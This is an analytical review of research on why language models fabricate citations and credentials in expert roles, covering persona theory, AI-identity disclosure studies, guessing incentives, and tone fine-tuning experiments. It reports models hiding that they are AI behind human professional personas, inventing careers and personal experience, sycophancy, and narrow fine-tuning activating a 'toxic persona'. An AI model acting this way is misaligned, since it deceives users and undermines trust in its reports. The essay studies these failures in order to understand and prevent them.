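Mode collapse can spread a favoured form of answer, but it leads to invented sources only when that form includes a source and the model has no real one to cite. A model that always responds "I know of no relevant study" has collapsed just as completely as one that always cites Keller and Moser, but without inventing a source.

When the favoured answer is wrong, collapse can make the error more consistent. In experiments that followed Olmo 3 through its training stages, taking the most common of 16 answers usually helped on mathematics but lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, because the models converged on popular misconceptions. Accuracy fell for all the models, so the result isn't evidence that preference tuning created the misconceptions. It also concerns repeated misconceptions rather than invented studies.

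None of the studies in this section measures mode collapse and invented sources together, so the closest comparison is between separate studies of different models. Naboulsi found that most of the rise in fabricated citations came with SFT, and Karouzos and colleagues found the same for the loss of variety. The two changes may be connected, but SFT alters so much about how a base model answers that they could easily coincide without one causing the other.

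## Why would a model in an expert role invent an answer?

Mode collapse may explain why a model cites a source in nearly every answer, but a model with nothing to cite could still say that it has no source. Researchers have suggested three reasons why it might invent one. It may be continuing a role, much as a novelist writes lines for a professor. Its training may have rewarded guessing. Or an internal signal that usually stops it from answering questions about unfamiliar names may have failed. All three could be true. No published experiment seems to have tested them directly on models that invent sources in an expert role.

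The role can come from a prompt or from training. An instruction such as "You are a senior analyst" creates a prompted persona, which lasts only as long as the instruction is in the prompt. DPO on pairs chosen for their professional tone creates a trained persona by changing the model's parameters. Most experiments on expert roles use prompts, so their results may not apply to trained personas.

### Writing lines for a character

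*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), describes an AI assistant as a character. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of people, so it has to learn how each kind talks and what they would know. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, and the model writes that character's side of the conversation. The paper credits janus and others with earlier versions of this idea.

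One way to predict what a training example will teach is to ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. For instance, models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests have gone on to produce statements about wanting to harm people. This broad change did not occur when the training prompts asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but it now suggested an obedient programmer rather than a malicious one.

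We can ask the same question about the preference pair in which the better answer cites Keller and Moser. The pair points towards a character who knows the literature if nothing inside the model marks the study as fake, and towards a bluffer if something does. Marks and colleagues do not discuss citations, so this is only an extension of their reasoning.

The idea that a model is continuing an expert role explains why it gives a citation better than it explains why the citation is false. Experts mostly cite real studies, so a perfect imitation of an expert would too. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have intended the mistake, or may not know the boiling point. An author who doesn't know it will get it wrong even when writing a brilliant physicist. Similarly, a model writing as an expert may invent plausible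 names when it doesn't remember the literature.

A model can invent a credential without such a gap. When it plays a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, the claim to that experience is true of the character, even though it is false of the software. The therapy chatbots that claimed to be licensed are therefore weak evidence about invented studies.

Models also add human details that nobody assigned to them. One Claude model that ran a vending machine business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to the many human characters in the pretraining text.

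Marks and colleagues say current evidence does not settle how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. One view is that the model resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. The opposite view is that the character is a mask, and the model behind it has goals that studying the character would not reveal.

The account given by Marks and colleagues is also hard to refute. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then corrected itself, which is not how people usually talk. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. They may be right, but no citation could count against their theory if a convincing one is treated as role-playing and an absurd one as bad role-playing.

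### Do models in professional roles admit to being AI?

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested sixteen open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received one of six instructions. Four described a human professional, one described an AI assistant, and one was blank. The model then answered four questions in a fixed order, beginning with how it had acquired its knowledge and expertise. A judge model checked whether each of the 19,200 answers acknowledged being from an AI, even indirectly, such as by mentioning training data.

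| Instruction | Acknowledged being AI, first question | Average over all four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 100% | 99.8% |
| AI assistant | 100% | 99.9% |
| Financial adviser | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 24.0% |

The models could clearly describe themselves as AI, but they often did not when given a professional role. In one conversation, a model playing a neurosurgeon recounted medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. The instruction had mentioned only renown, 25 years of experience and top medical centres, so the model made up those details.

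A second experiment varied the neurosurgeon instruction. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the disclosure rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, while adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered the rate to 12.4%. These results fit role continuation fairly well, because a surgeon can be committed to honesty in general, and the word "roleplaying" gives the model a reason to stay in character. They also fit the simpler explanation that models follow specific instructions better than vague ones. The effect of the specific instruction ranged from a drop of 8.0 percentage points to a rise of 89.5.

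A model's size was a poor guide to its behavior. Averaged over the four professional roles, the rate was 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 34.7% for Gemma 3 4B. Two versions of Qwen3 both have 235 billion parameters, but the rate was 73.0% for the ordinary version and 24.4% for the reasoning version. This difference probably comes from their training, though the study cannot show which part of it.

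These rates do not measure how often the models invented credentials. An answer can omit that it comes from an AI without making a false claim, or mention training data and still describe a fictional career. Diep also used only one wording per role, so the gap between the adviser and the neurosurgeon may come from the phrase "25 years" rather than the profession.

None of the four questions directly asked whether the model was an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) puts such questions in a separate category because answering them requires no inference about what the user wants to know. A model that gives a surgeon's biography when asked about its expertise might still truthfully say it is an AI when asked directly. Instructions other than professional roles can also matter. *RealityTest* (2026) cites a test of speech systems in which adversarial instructions suppressed disclosure.

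### Do expert roles make models less accurate?

People often begin a prompt by telling the model it is an expert, hoping for better answers. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested twelve roles on six open models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy was 71.6% with no role. It fell to 68.0% with a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens.

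The size of the drop varied between models. The table shows accuracy on the same test for the three models that were neither reasoning models nor built from several expert networks. The matching role is the one closest to the question's subject.

| Model | No added role | Matching role | Average of all twelve roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
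| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |

An unsuitable role did about as much damage as a suitable one, so the drop seems to come from adding a character description rather than from claiming expertise. Llama's score in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than choosing among four options at random. The "expert" prompt there described a helpful assistant, because Hu and colleagues had no social scientist role. They scored the test by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, so the prompt may have disrupted how the model chose a letter without affecting what it could recall.

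On open-ended questions, which a judge model scored from 1 to 10, expert roles raised the average score by 0.60 in science and engineering and by 0.65 in extracting information from text. They lowered it by 0.65 in coding and 0.20 in the humanities. Each category had ten questions, so the smaller changes mean little. Hu and colleagues say that the science role added no knowledge but made the answers' structure closer to what the judge expected.

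In one example, Mistral 7B had to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but miscounted the outcomes when given the role of a "rigorous mathematician" who double-checks every step.

Neither test measures invented sources, because a model choosing between four letters can't cite anything and the judge did not look up references. If an expert role makes a small model look more professional but recall fewer facts, the model would plausibly invent more sources, but the drop in multiple-choice accuracy can't show that it does.

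### Why guessing scores better than "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because the usual tests reward it. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, the expected score from guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

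When a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score from guessing is then

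p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
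| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank such an answer below a fair one that contained a hallucination. A developer who wants high scores therefore has a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

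Preference tuning could encourage guessing even more. A wrong guess on a benchmark gets nothing, but an invented source gets full credit from a rater who doesn't check it. Kalai and colleagues do not make this calculation, but suppose that a cited source earns 1 point, or loses 1 point if the rater checks it and finds that it doesn't exist, and that an answer without a source earns nothing. If the rater checks a share c of sources, and a model's guessed source has probability p of being real, the expected score is 1 − 2c(1 − p). With p at 2% and one source in ten checked, the expected score is about 0.80. The rater would have to check more than half of the sources before inventing one scored worse on average than citing none.

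Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model would produce false answers in the first place. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't memorised. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should get at least 20% of such facts wrong. Most academic papers are obscure too. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper on the same theory, opens with the example of models citing articles that do not exist.

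Models can invent answers without being given an expert role. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong. DeepSeek V3 gave three different wrong dates for his birthday, even though the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it.

The arithmetic shows that an incentive exists, but the paper includes no training experiment that measures its effect. The incentive also doesn't easily explain why most of the rise in fabricated citations in Naboulsi's study came with SFT, which doesn't score the model's answers and so can't directly reward guessing. Developers may still choose their SFT data by looking at benchmark results, which would introduce the incentive indirectly. The incentive also applies whatever role the model has, so it can't explain why a model would behave differently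 as an analyst than as an ordinary assistant. Raters might be less willing to accept "I don't know" from an analyst, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### How a model detects an unfamiliar name

Some models have internal signals that show whether they know anything about a person or thing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found these signals with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active when the model could recall facts about an athlete, for example, and others when it could not.

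The experiments in *Do I Know This Entity?* also changed these signals directly inside the model. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the model refuse questions about people it knew, while strengthening the "known" signal made it invent details about unfamiliar people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. These interventions are stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

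Anthropic's researchers found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer by default. Features for familiar names switch this circuit off. The researchers suggest that hallucinations often happen when it switches off by mistake.

This could easily happen with references. A model may recognise a famous researcher's name but remember none of the researcher's papers, so the default switches off and the model has to make up a title. Keller and Moser are a harder case because the question about pasta contains no name to recognise. The model generates the names itself, and a signal that responds to names in a question may come too late to stop it.

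An expert role could also act through the familiarity signal. It might weaken the default to decline, since experts in the pretraining text usually answer people's questions. Or it might leave the signal intact and make a citation more likely at the end of a sentence. These two possibilities call for different remedies, but the experiments on familiar names did not compare models with and without a role.

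### What carries over from a prompt to training?

The best evidence that prompts and training can have similar effects comes from research on persona vectors. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate correspond to directions, or vectors, in a model's hidden states. According to Marks and colleagues, adding a trait's vector to the hidden states makes the model show that trait. A system prompt, examples in the conversation or training data can each strengthen or weaken the same vector.

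If prompting and training a model to take on a role produce the same internal state, findings about prompted roles may partly apply to trained ones. But a hallucination vector doesn't represent expertise, so someone would still have to show that an expert role, or tuning for a professional tone, strengthens that vector.

Teaching a model to give wrong answers in one field, such as medicine, can make it behave badly in others. OpenAI's researchers looked inside versions of GPT-4o that had changed in this way and found that a feature they called the "toxic persona" had become more active. The bad behaviour increased when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they weakened it. In pretraining text, the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the later training seems to have drawn on a character type that the model already had.

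A toxic character is very different from a polished consultant, so this result does not show that a professional tone leads to false claims. It is more relevant to the content of the preference pairs. If the chosen answers contain many statements that the model can recognise as false, training on them might strengthen a dishonest character as well as a habit of citing sources. Training on a few invented studies that the model can't recognise as fake would be less likely to have this effect.

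Marks and colleagues also describe research which found that a model's internal states for the default Assistant are close to those for helpful, professional human characters. Post-training may therefore already have moved an ordinary chatbot part of the way towards an expert role. That could help explain why Naboulsi's models invented so many citations without being given a role, although the two studies are unconnected.

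Hu and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between prompting a model to take expert roles and training it on the answers it gives in those roles. They trained a small set of added weights to reproduce the answers without the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting with matching roles cut MMLU accuracy from 68.4% to 46.3%, but the trained version scored 68.4% again. For Qwen2.5 7B, the trained version scored slightly lower than the prompted one, 67.4% against 69.0%.

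The Llama result may only mean that the training failed to instill the role. Prompting Llama with a role raised its refusal rate on harmful requests from 52.9% to 62.0%, but the trained version refused only 51.4% of them, so training removed the benefit along with the damage. At the least, prompted and trained versions of a role can behave very differently, even when one is derived from the other.

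Diep's study found that models have the information that they are AI but may not disclose it unasked. This finding is also specific to the study's prompts, which assigned a human biography. A company that tunes its assistant for a professional tone normally leaves it as an AI assistant, and in that condition nearly every answer in the study acknowledged that the model was an AI. The company also can't assume that an added sentence about honesty will work as well against a trained habit as against a prompted role.

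### Does a model invent sources to sustain its persona?

A fake study makes a model's answer sound more like an expert's, so it is reasonable to describe the model as making up the study "to sustain the persona". Taken as an explanation, the phrase also claims that the study is there because the model was keeping up the role. But the model would write the same sentence if it had merely learned that a surname and a year tend to follow a claim, so the sentence alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

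Researchers can unintentionally build a motive into their measurements. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a paper on controlling personas, defines hallucination as fabricating details "in order to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative". A judge model that scores answers against this definition can detect false statements and a confident tone, but not the purpose of the false statements. A vector extracted with such a definition would probably capture confident fabrication, whatever its cause. Diep more carefully uses "credential fabrication" only to describe behaviour, "without attributing intent to deceive".

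Marks and colleagues argue that it makes sense to talk about the character's motives, even if the underlying model has none to talk about. These motives explain less about invented answers than one might expect. The fictional neurosurgeon has no motive to invent a residency, because in the fiction the residency happened. Similarly, a character who cites a fake study would have a motive if it knew the study was fake, but not if its author could not tell real studies from fake ones.

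A stronger case for a motive would need evidence that the model represents the source as invented while it writes the citation, and that it invents more when an honest answer would threaten its role. The model should also stop inventing sources when it has no role to protect, but ordinary chatbots had no such role when they invented the dissertation titles.

### Testing whether the role causes the invention

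The simplest experiment would give one model the same questions under different instructions and count the invented sources. Comparing an expert prompt with a blank one would not be enough, because an expert description also adds length, suggests a formal style and hints that the user wants evidence. Useful comparisons would include an equally long description of a non-expert, a request for a professional style without a role, and a description of an expert who does not quote literature from memory. The experiment should run each prompt with and without a request for sources.

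The questions could use Naboulsi's mix of well-known, obscure and nonexistent works. The experiment would need about 350 questions per condition to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of answers with an invented source, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

The count should measure separately how often the model cites and what share of its citations are fake. As with mode collapse, an expert role could increase the number of fake citations simply by making the model cite more. But if the citation rate stayed at 40% and the fake share rose from half to three quarters, the role would have made each citation less trustworthy.

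To help explain the effect, researchers could then measure the familiarity signal inside the model with and without the role. Next, they could keep the role but reset the signal to its value without the role. If the extra inventions disappeared, the role would be acting through that signal. If they remained, a habit of citing would be a more likely explanation.

Researchers would learn little about DPO from an experiment with prompts. To study a trained persona, they would have to tune copies of the same model on preference pairs that differ in tone but not in sources, and then give every copy the same neutral prompt.

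## Is the tone to blame, or the training data?

No published experiment seems to have used preference pairs that differ only in tone, but three studies have trained models for a particular tone and then tested their accuracy. One used DPO on a very small model. The other two relied mainly on SFT, and their findings conflict on whether the tone or the training data lowers accuracy. None of the three counted invented sources.

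### DPO with authoritative, persuasive and sycophantic answers

In *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a Stanford course report, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters, on about 460,000 example conversations and then trained four copies with DPO. One copy learned from UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset. For the other three, Gemma 3 12B, a larger open model, wrote new chosen answers in an authoritative, persuasive or sycophantic tone. It was supposed to keep the original content, and the rejected answers stayed the same.

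The report's main accuracy score is the share of comparisons a model wins against the other five models across five tests. The table also gives the simple average of the five test scores and the score on Natural Questions, the one of the five that consists of factual questions.

| Model | Comparisons won | Average test score | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 48.6% | 62.3% |
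| After SFT | 0.78 | 51.4% | 61.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.56 | 49.4% | 63.0% |
| Authoritative DPO | 0.30 | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Persuasive DPO | 0.68 | 51.2% | 57.3% |
| Sycophantic DPO | 0.40 | 49.0% | 58.5% |

The authoritative model's average test score was only 2.6 points below the SFT model's and 0.6 points below ordinary DPO's. It seems to have lost more than half its accuracy in the first column because that score is based on comparisons between models, and a model that does slightly worse than every other model wins none of them. Some of the gaps may also be due to chance. The scores on one test, BoolQ, are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 questions.

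The Natural Questions results are slightly more concerning, because all three stylised models did worse than both the SFT model and the ordinary DPO model. But a model this small could hardly answer 57% to 63% of such questions from memory, so the test probably supplied a passage containing the answer. If so, it measured reading more than recall.

Even the small loss may come from the training settings rather than the tone. Ordinary DPO ran for two passes over the data with beta at 0.1. The stylised versions ran for 100 steps with beta at 0.0075, because their outputs had degenerated under other settings. At the lower beta, the margin has to grow about 13 times as far before DPO's weighting term falls by the same amount, so training kept the stylised versions much less close to the reference model.

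The chosen answers changed in tone and in who wrote them, so the stylised models could have picked up other traits of Gemma's writing. Comparing these models with ones trained on chosen answers that Gemma had rewritten in a neutral tone would have helped to separate the effect of tone from the effect of those traits.

Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira suggest that the authoritative data encouraged overconfidence, because the model trained on it had half the SFT model's calibration score. This score is again the share of comparisons won. The underlying calibration error, where lower is better, averaged 0.149 after SFT, 0.170 after authoritative DPO and 0.180 after ordinary DPO. So the authoritative model was slightly better calibrated than the one trained on ordinary preferences.

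The three stylised models had the same settings and the same author, so comparing them is fair. The persuasive model did best on average, but it also produced the report's clearest example of an invented credential. It recommended a solution in an answer about the software Blender and added, "I've done it countless times, and the results are truly remarkable." The tests that ranked this model above the others could not detect such claims. Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira do not say how often it made them, or whether Gemma's answers contained similar ones.

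### Training models to be warm

Research on warmth uses larger models and better controls. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. They told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warm, friendly style while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy, then checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

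They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the warm replies using SFT. On plain questions, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA (medical exam questions), 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on prompts about conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on TriviaQA (general knowledge). The average rise was 7.4 points.

The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but that range must describe particular models and conditions, because the averages in the results are lower. The gap between warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

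Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to find out whether warmth was responsible:

- On general tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The training had therefore not damaged the models across the board.
- Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877. After adjusting for length, the rise in errors was still 7.0 points.
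- Telling three of the original models to be warm in a prompt, without any training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but by less and not as consistently.

The most important check was to train models on a cold version of the data, in which the same replies were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. A 2025 preprint of the study tested this on two models, and the final paper added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. The cold models had lower error rates than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

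This is good evidence that fine-tuning on ShareGPT does not have to make a model less accurate. It is weaker evidence about warmth itself, because warm and cold replies can differ in other ways, as the paper acknowledges. For example, a concise reply has less room for mistakes. GPT-4o also trained at a lower learning rate on the cold data than on the warm data, so the cold version may have changed less. The smallest model, Llama 8B, had no cold version.

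A professional voice is in some ways closer to the cold style than to the warm one. If a company's preferred answers are direct, concise and neutral, these results are fairly reassuring. They are less informative about an expert manner that includes confident claims and references, because neither style in the experiment required either.

The scoring also left out most answers in which a model refused or said it did not know. The error rates therefore measure how often a model was wrong when it answered. They can't show whether warmth made a model more likely to guess, which may matter more for invented sources.

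### Fine-tuning without changing the tone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier study blamed the wrong thing. They point out that a model can get worse simply because the fine-tuning data differs from the tests, which they call distribution shift. For instance, ShareGPT consists of long conversations, whereas most tests ask a single question.

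To measure this, they prepared 15,870 ShareGPT conversations in three versions. The no-tone version kept ChatGPT's original replies. The warm version used the same rewriting instructions as Ibrahim and colleagues. The adaptive version matched the tone to the subject, with direct answers to factual questions and warm ones to people in distress. They used SFT to train Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters, on each version.

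The table shows how the scores changed, in percentage points, on the four datasets that the earlier study used. The honesty score on MASK measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally.

| Test | Llama, no-tone | Llama, warm | Qwen, no-tone | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, no-tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
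| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| MASK honesty | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

Training on the original replies clearly did harm, often as much as training on the warm ones. The full study has ten tests besides the one for empathy, which makes 30 comparisons across the three models. The warm version scored higher than the no-tone version in 16 of them, lower in 11 and the same in 3. Most of the losses occurred without the warm tone, so a researcher who compared only the original and warm models would have wrongly blamed warmth for them.

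The results on TriviaQA, the test closest to plain factual recall, support this argument less well. Llama and Qwen lost 4 more points with warm data than with no-tone data, although DeepSeek lost 9 fewer. TriviaQA counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected wording, so a chatty answer can be marked wrong without containing an error. With 500 questions and apparently one training run per version, a gap of 4 points could also be chance.

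The no-tone version is an imperfect control because its replies are ChatGPT's own, while another model rewrote the warm ones. Rewriting may have improved the text in ways that hid some of the harm caused by the warmth. A control rewritten in a neutral tone would avoid this problem. The cold replies in the earlier study come closer to such a control, but Shi and colleagues do not discuss that experiment.

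### When the data matches the tests

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples on subjects closer to the tests, such as mathematics, medicine and mental health. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers in a warm tone throughout and another in adaptive tones. Most scores changed little. After warm training, Llama's TriviaQA score stayed at 66% and DeepSeek's at 49%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the earlier losses came mainly from the mismatch between the training data and the tests.

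That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment changed the amount of training as well as the subjects. The new dataset was less than a third the size of the old one, so the models had less opportunity to forget. This time there was also no version without the tone.

Uniform warmth still lowered the MASK honesty score in all three models, from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. The adaptive versions scored 42%, 51% and 62%. The warm and adaptive versions learned from the same prompts, with the same author and settings, so a general mismatch with the tests can't easily explain why the adaptive ones were more honest. MASK has only 125 questions, so the smallest of these gaps is uncertain, but all the gaps are in the same direction.

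Tone might not be the whole explanation even here. GPT-4o wrote each set of answers from the prompts, so the two sets may differ in what they assert. For example, a firm answer probably corrects a user's mistake more often than a warm one does.

The study's prompting results also suggest that distribution shift doesn't explain everything, because a prompt leaves a model's parameters unchanged. With the earlier study's warm instructions in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. Llama's scores fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 43% to 22% on medical reasoning. But warmth didn't always reduce accuracy. The same prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped the model to organise its work.

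According to the abstract, warmth "is not the root cause", but the body of the paper attributes the losses to both the data and the tone. The body's explanation fits the evidence better.

### Rewarding empathy

In one experiment, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 3,000 prompts using reinforcement learning, which is closer to preference tuning than supervised fine-tuning is. A judge model scored the empathy of each answer, and a smaller part of the reward covered general quality, including accuracy. The judge had no reference answers to check against.

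The model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and its MASK honesty score fell from 26% to 20%. Its mathematics and TruthfulQA scores didn't change, and its MedQA score rose by 2 points.

This result looks more like the trade-off that Ibrahim and colleagues described than like the claim in the newer paper's title. But it comes from one run on one model, and nobody trained a second copy with a reward for something other than empathy, so the loss in factual recall could come from the reward for empathy or from any extra training of this kind.

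### A matching tone does not prevent invention

Adaptive tone had mixed results in these experiments. It is an attractive compromise because a model could comfort a grieving user and still correct a factual mistake bluntly. With the smaller dataset, Llama resisted agreeing with the user's opinions in 9.6% of cases after adaptive training, up from 3.7%, but it still agreed more than 90% of the time.

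One sample answer in the paper shows a problem that these scores don't capture. A user asks which charity was founded in London in 1961 after the article "The Forgotten Prisoners" appeared in *The Observer*. The adaptive DeepSeek model correctly names Amnesty International, but it dates the article to November 1960 instead of May 1961 and wrongly says it was about prisoners held without trial in Northern Ireland. The warm model names the charity in a short reply without these false details.

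One example can't show which tone leads to more invention. But a test that checks only the charity's name would give both answers full marks, so a model could keep its accuracy score while adding more false support to its answers.

### Can both studies be right?

The two studies trained their models by very different amounts. Ibrahim and colleagues went through 1,617 conversations twice. Shi and colleagues went through 15,870 once, nearly five times as many counting repeats, at twice the learning rate used for the earlier open models. Heavy training on mismatched data could cause enough general damage to hide an effect of tone that lighter training might leave visible.

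Model size may matter too. The cold models that kept their accuracy had at least 32 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4o, whose size is undisclosed. All the no-tone models had 8 billion. No experiment has compared cold, warm and no-tone data on the same models, so the effect of size remains a guess.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to current commercial models. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on stock phrases and sycophancy for eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest ones.

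### Facts that the model does not know

Even true facts in the training data can harm a model if it didn't learn them in pretraining. Suppose a real study measured how long pasta takes to cook at high altitude, but the model learned nothing about it in pretraining. SFT on an answer that cites this study trains the model to write a researcher's name without any stored information to support it. After enough examples like this, the model may learn to name a study whether or not it has information about one.

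Gekhman and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-M could already answer them, then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it got worse at answering questions about facts it had known before. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones.

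In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang and colleagues found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble those it was trained to give to other unfamiliar questions. If the training answers say "I don't know", the model tends to say so too. By the same logic, a model trained to answer such questions with a name and a year may make up a name and a year. The pilot study for FLAME, a training method designed to reduce hallucination, suggests a similar problem with training on unfamiliar information.

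These experiments used short factual answers, so they do not measure invented references in long, professional answers. But they fit Naboulsi's finding that most of the rise in fabricated citations came with SFT.

### Imitating a stronger model

A small model is especially likely to meet unfamiliar facts when it learns from a larger one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, including ShareGPT conversations. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but little of its knowledge. Training on broad imitation data did not improve their answers to factual questions and sometimes made them worse, though training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions did help.

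That paper is out of date as a general verdict on imitation. Developers have since greatly improved small models' mathematics by training them on the written reasoning of larger ones, and the DeepSeek model that Shi and colleagues tested was trained this way. But a model can apply a method of solving equations to new equations, while learning the name of one study does not help it recall another. Imitation is therefore less able to close the gap between style and factual knowledge.

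The no-tone results can serve as a newer test of the same problem, since those models also learned from ChatGPT's replies. All three models got worse at TriviaQA. Shi and colleagues attribute such losses to the difference between long conversations and single questions, but unfamiliar facts in the replies could have the same effect. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The Stanford experiment has this problem too, because Gemma 3 12B has 24 times as many parameters as the model that learned from it. If Gemma's answers contained more specific facts than the rejected ones, DPO would have rewarded the small model for being specific about things it did not know.

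The risk is somewhat different in SFT and DPO. SFT trains a model to reproduce every fact in an example answer. In DPO, a fact that appears in both answers largely cancels out, so unfamiliar facts matter most when they appear only in the chosen answers. The experiments by Gekhman and Gudibande used SFT, so this difference is an inference from the DPO formula.

### What would a clean test hold fixed?

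Only the Stanford comparisons concern DPO. The table lists what differed in each of the main comparisons apart from the tone.

| Comparison | Training method | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative and ordinary pairs | DPO | Author of the chosen answers, beta, length of training |
| Authoritative and persuasive pairs | DPO | None intended, but neither tone is neutral |
| Warm and cold replies | SFT | Perhaps conciseness; learning rate for GPT-4o |
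| Warm and original replies | SFT | A model had rewritten only the warm replies |
| Warm and adaptive answers | SFT | Perhaps the claims in the answers |
| Before and after a reward for empathy | Reinforcement learning | All other effects of the extra training |

A clean test of DPO could start with answers whose claims and sources people have checked. One model would rewrite each answer twice, once in a plain tone and once in a professional tone, keeping the claims, the sources and roughly the length. The two versions would form a preference pair. Researchers would train one copy of a model to prefer the professional version and another to prefer the plain one. Both copies would train on the same text, with only the preference labels reversed.

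A third copy would train on the same pairs with random labels, to show what DPO does when the pairs favour neither tone. All the copies would need the same beta and number of steps. The researchers should repeat each run several times and measure how far each copy moves from the reference model, since one tone may be easier to learn than another. They would then count the invented sources in each copy's answers to neutral prompts.

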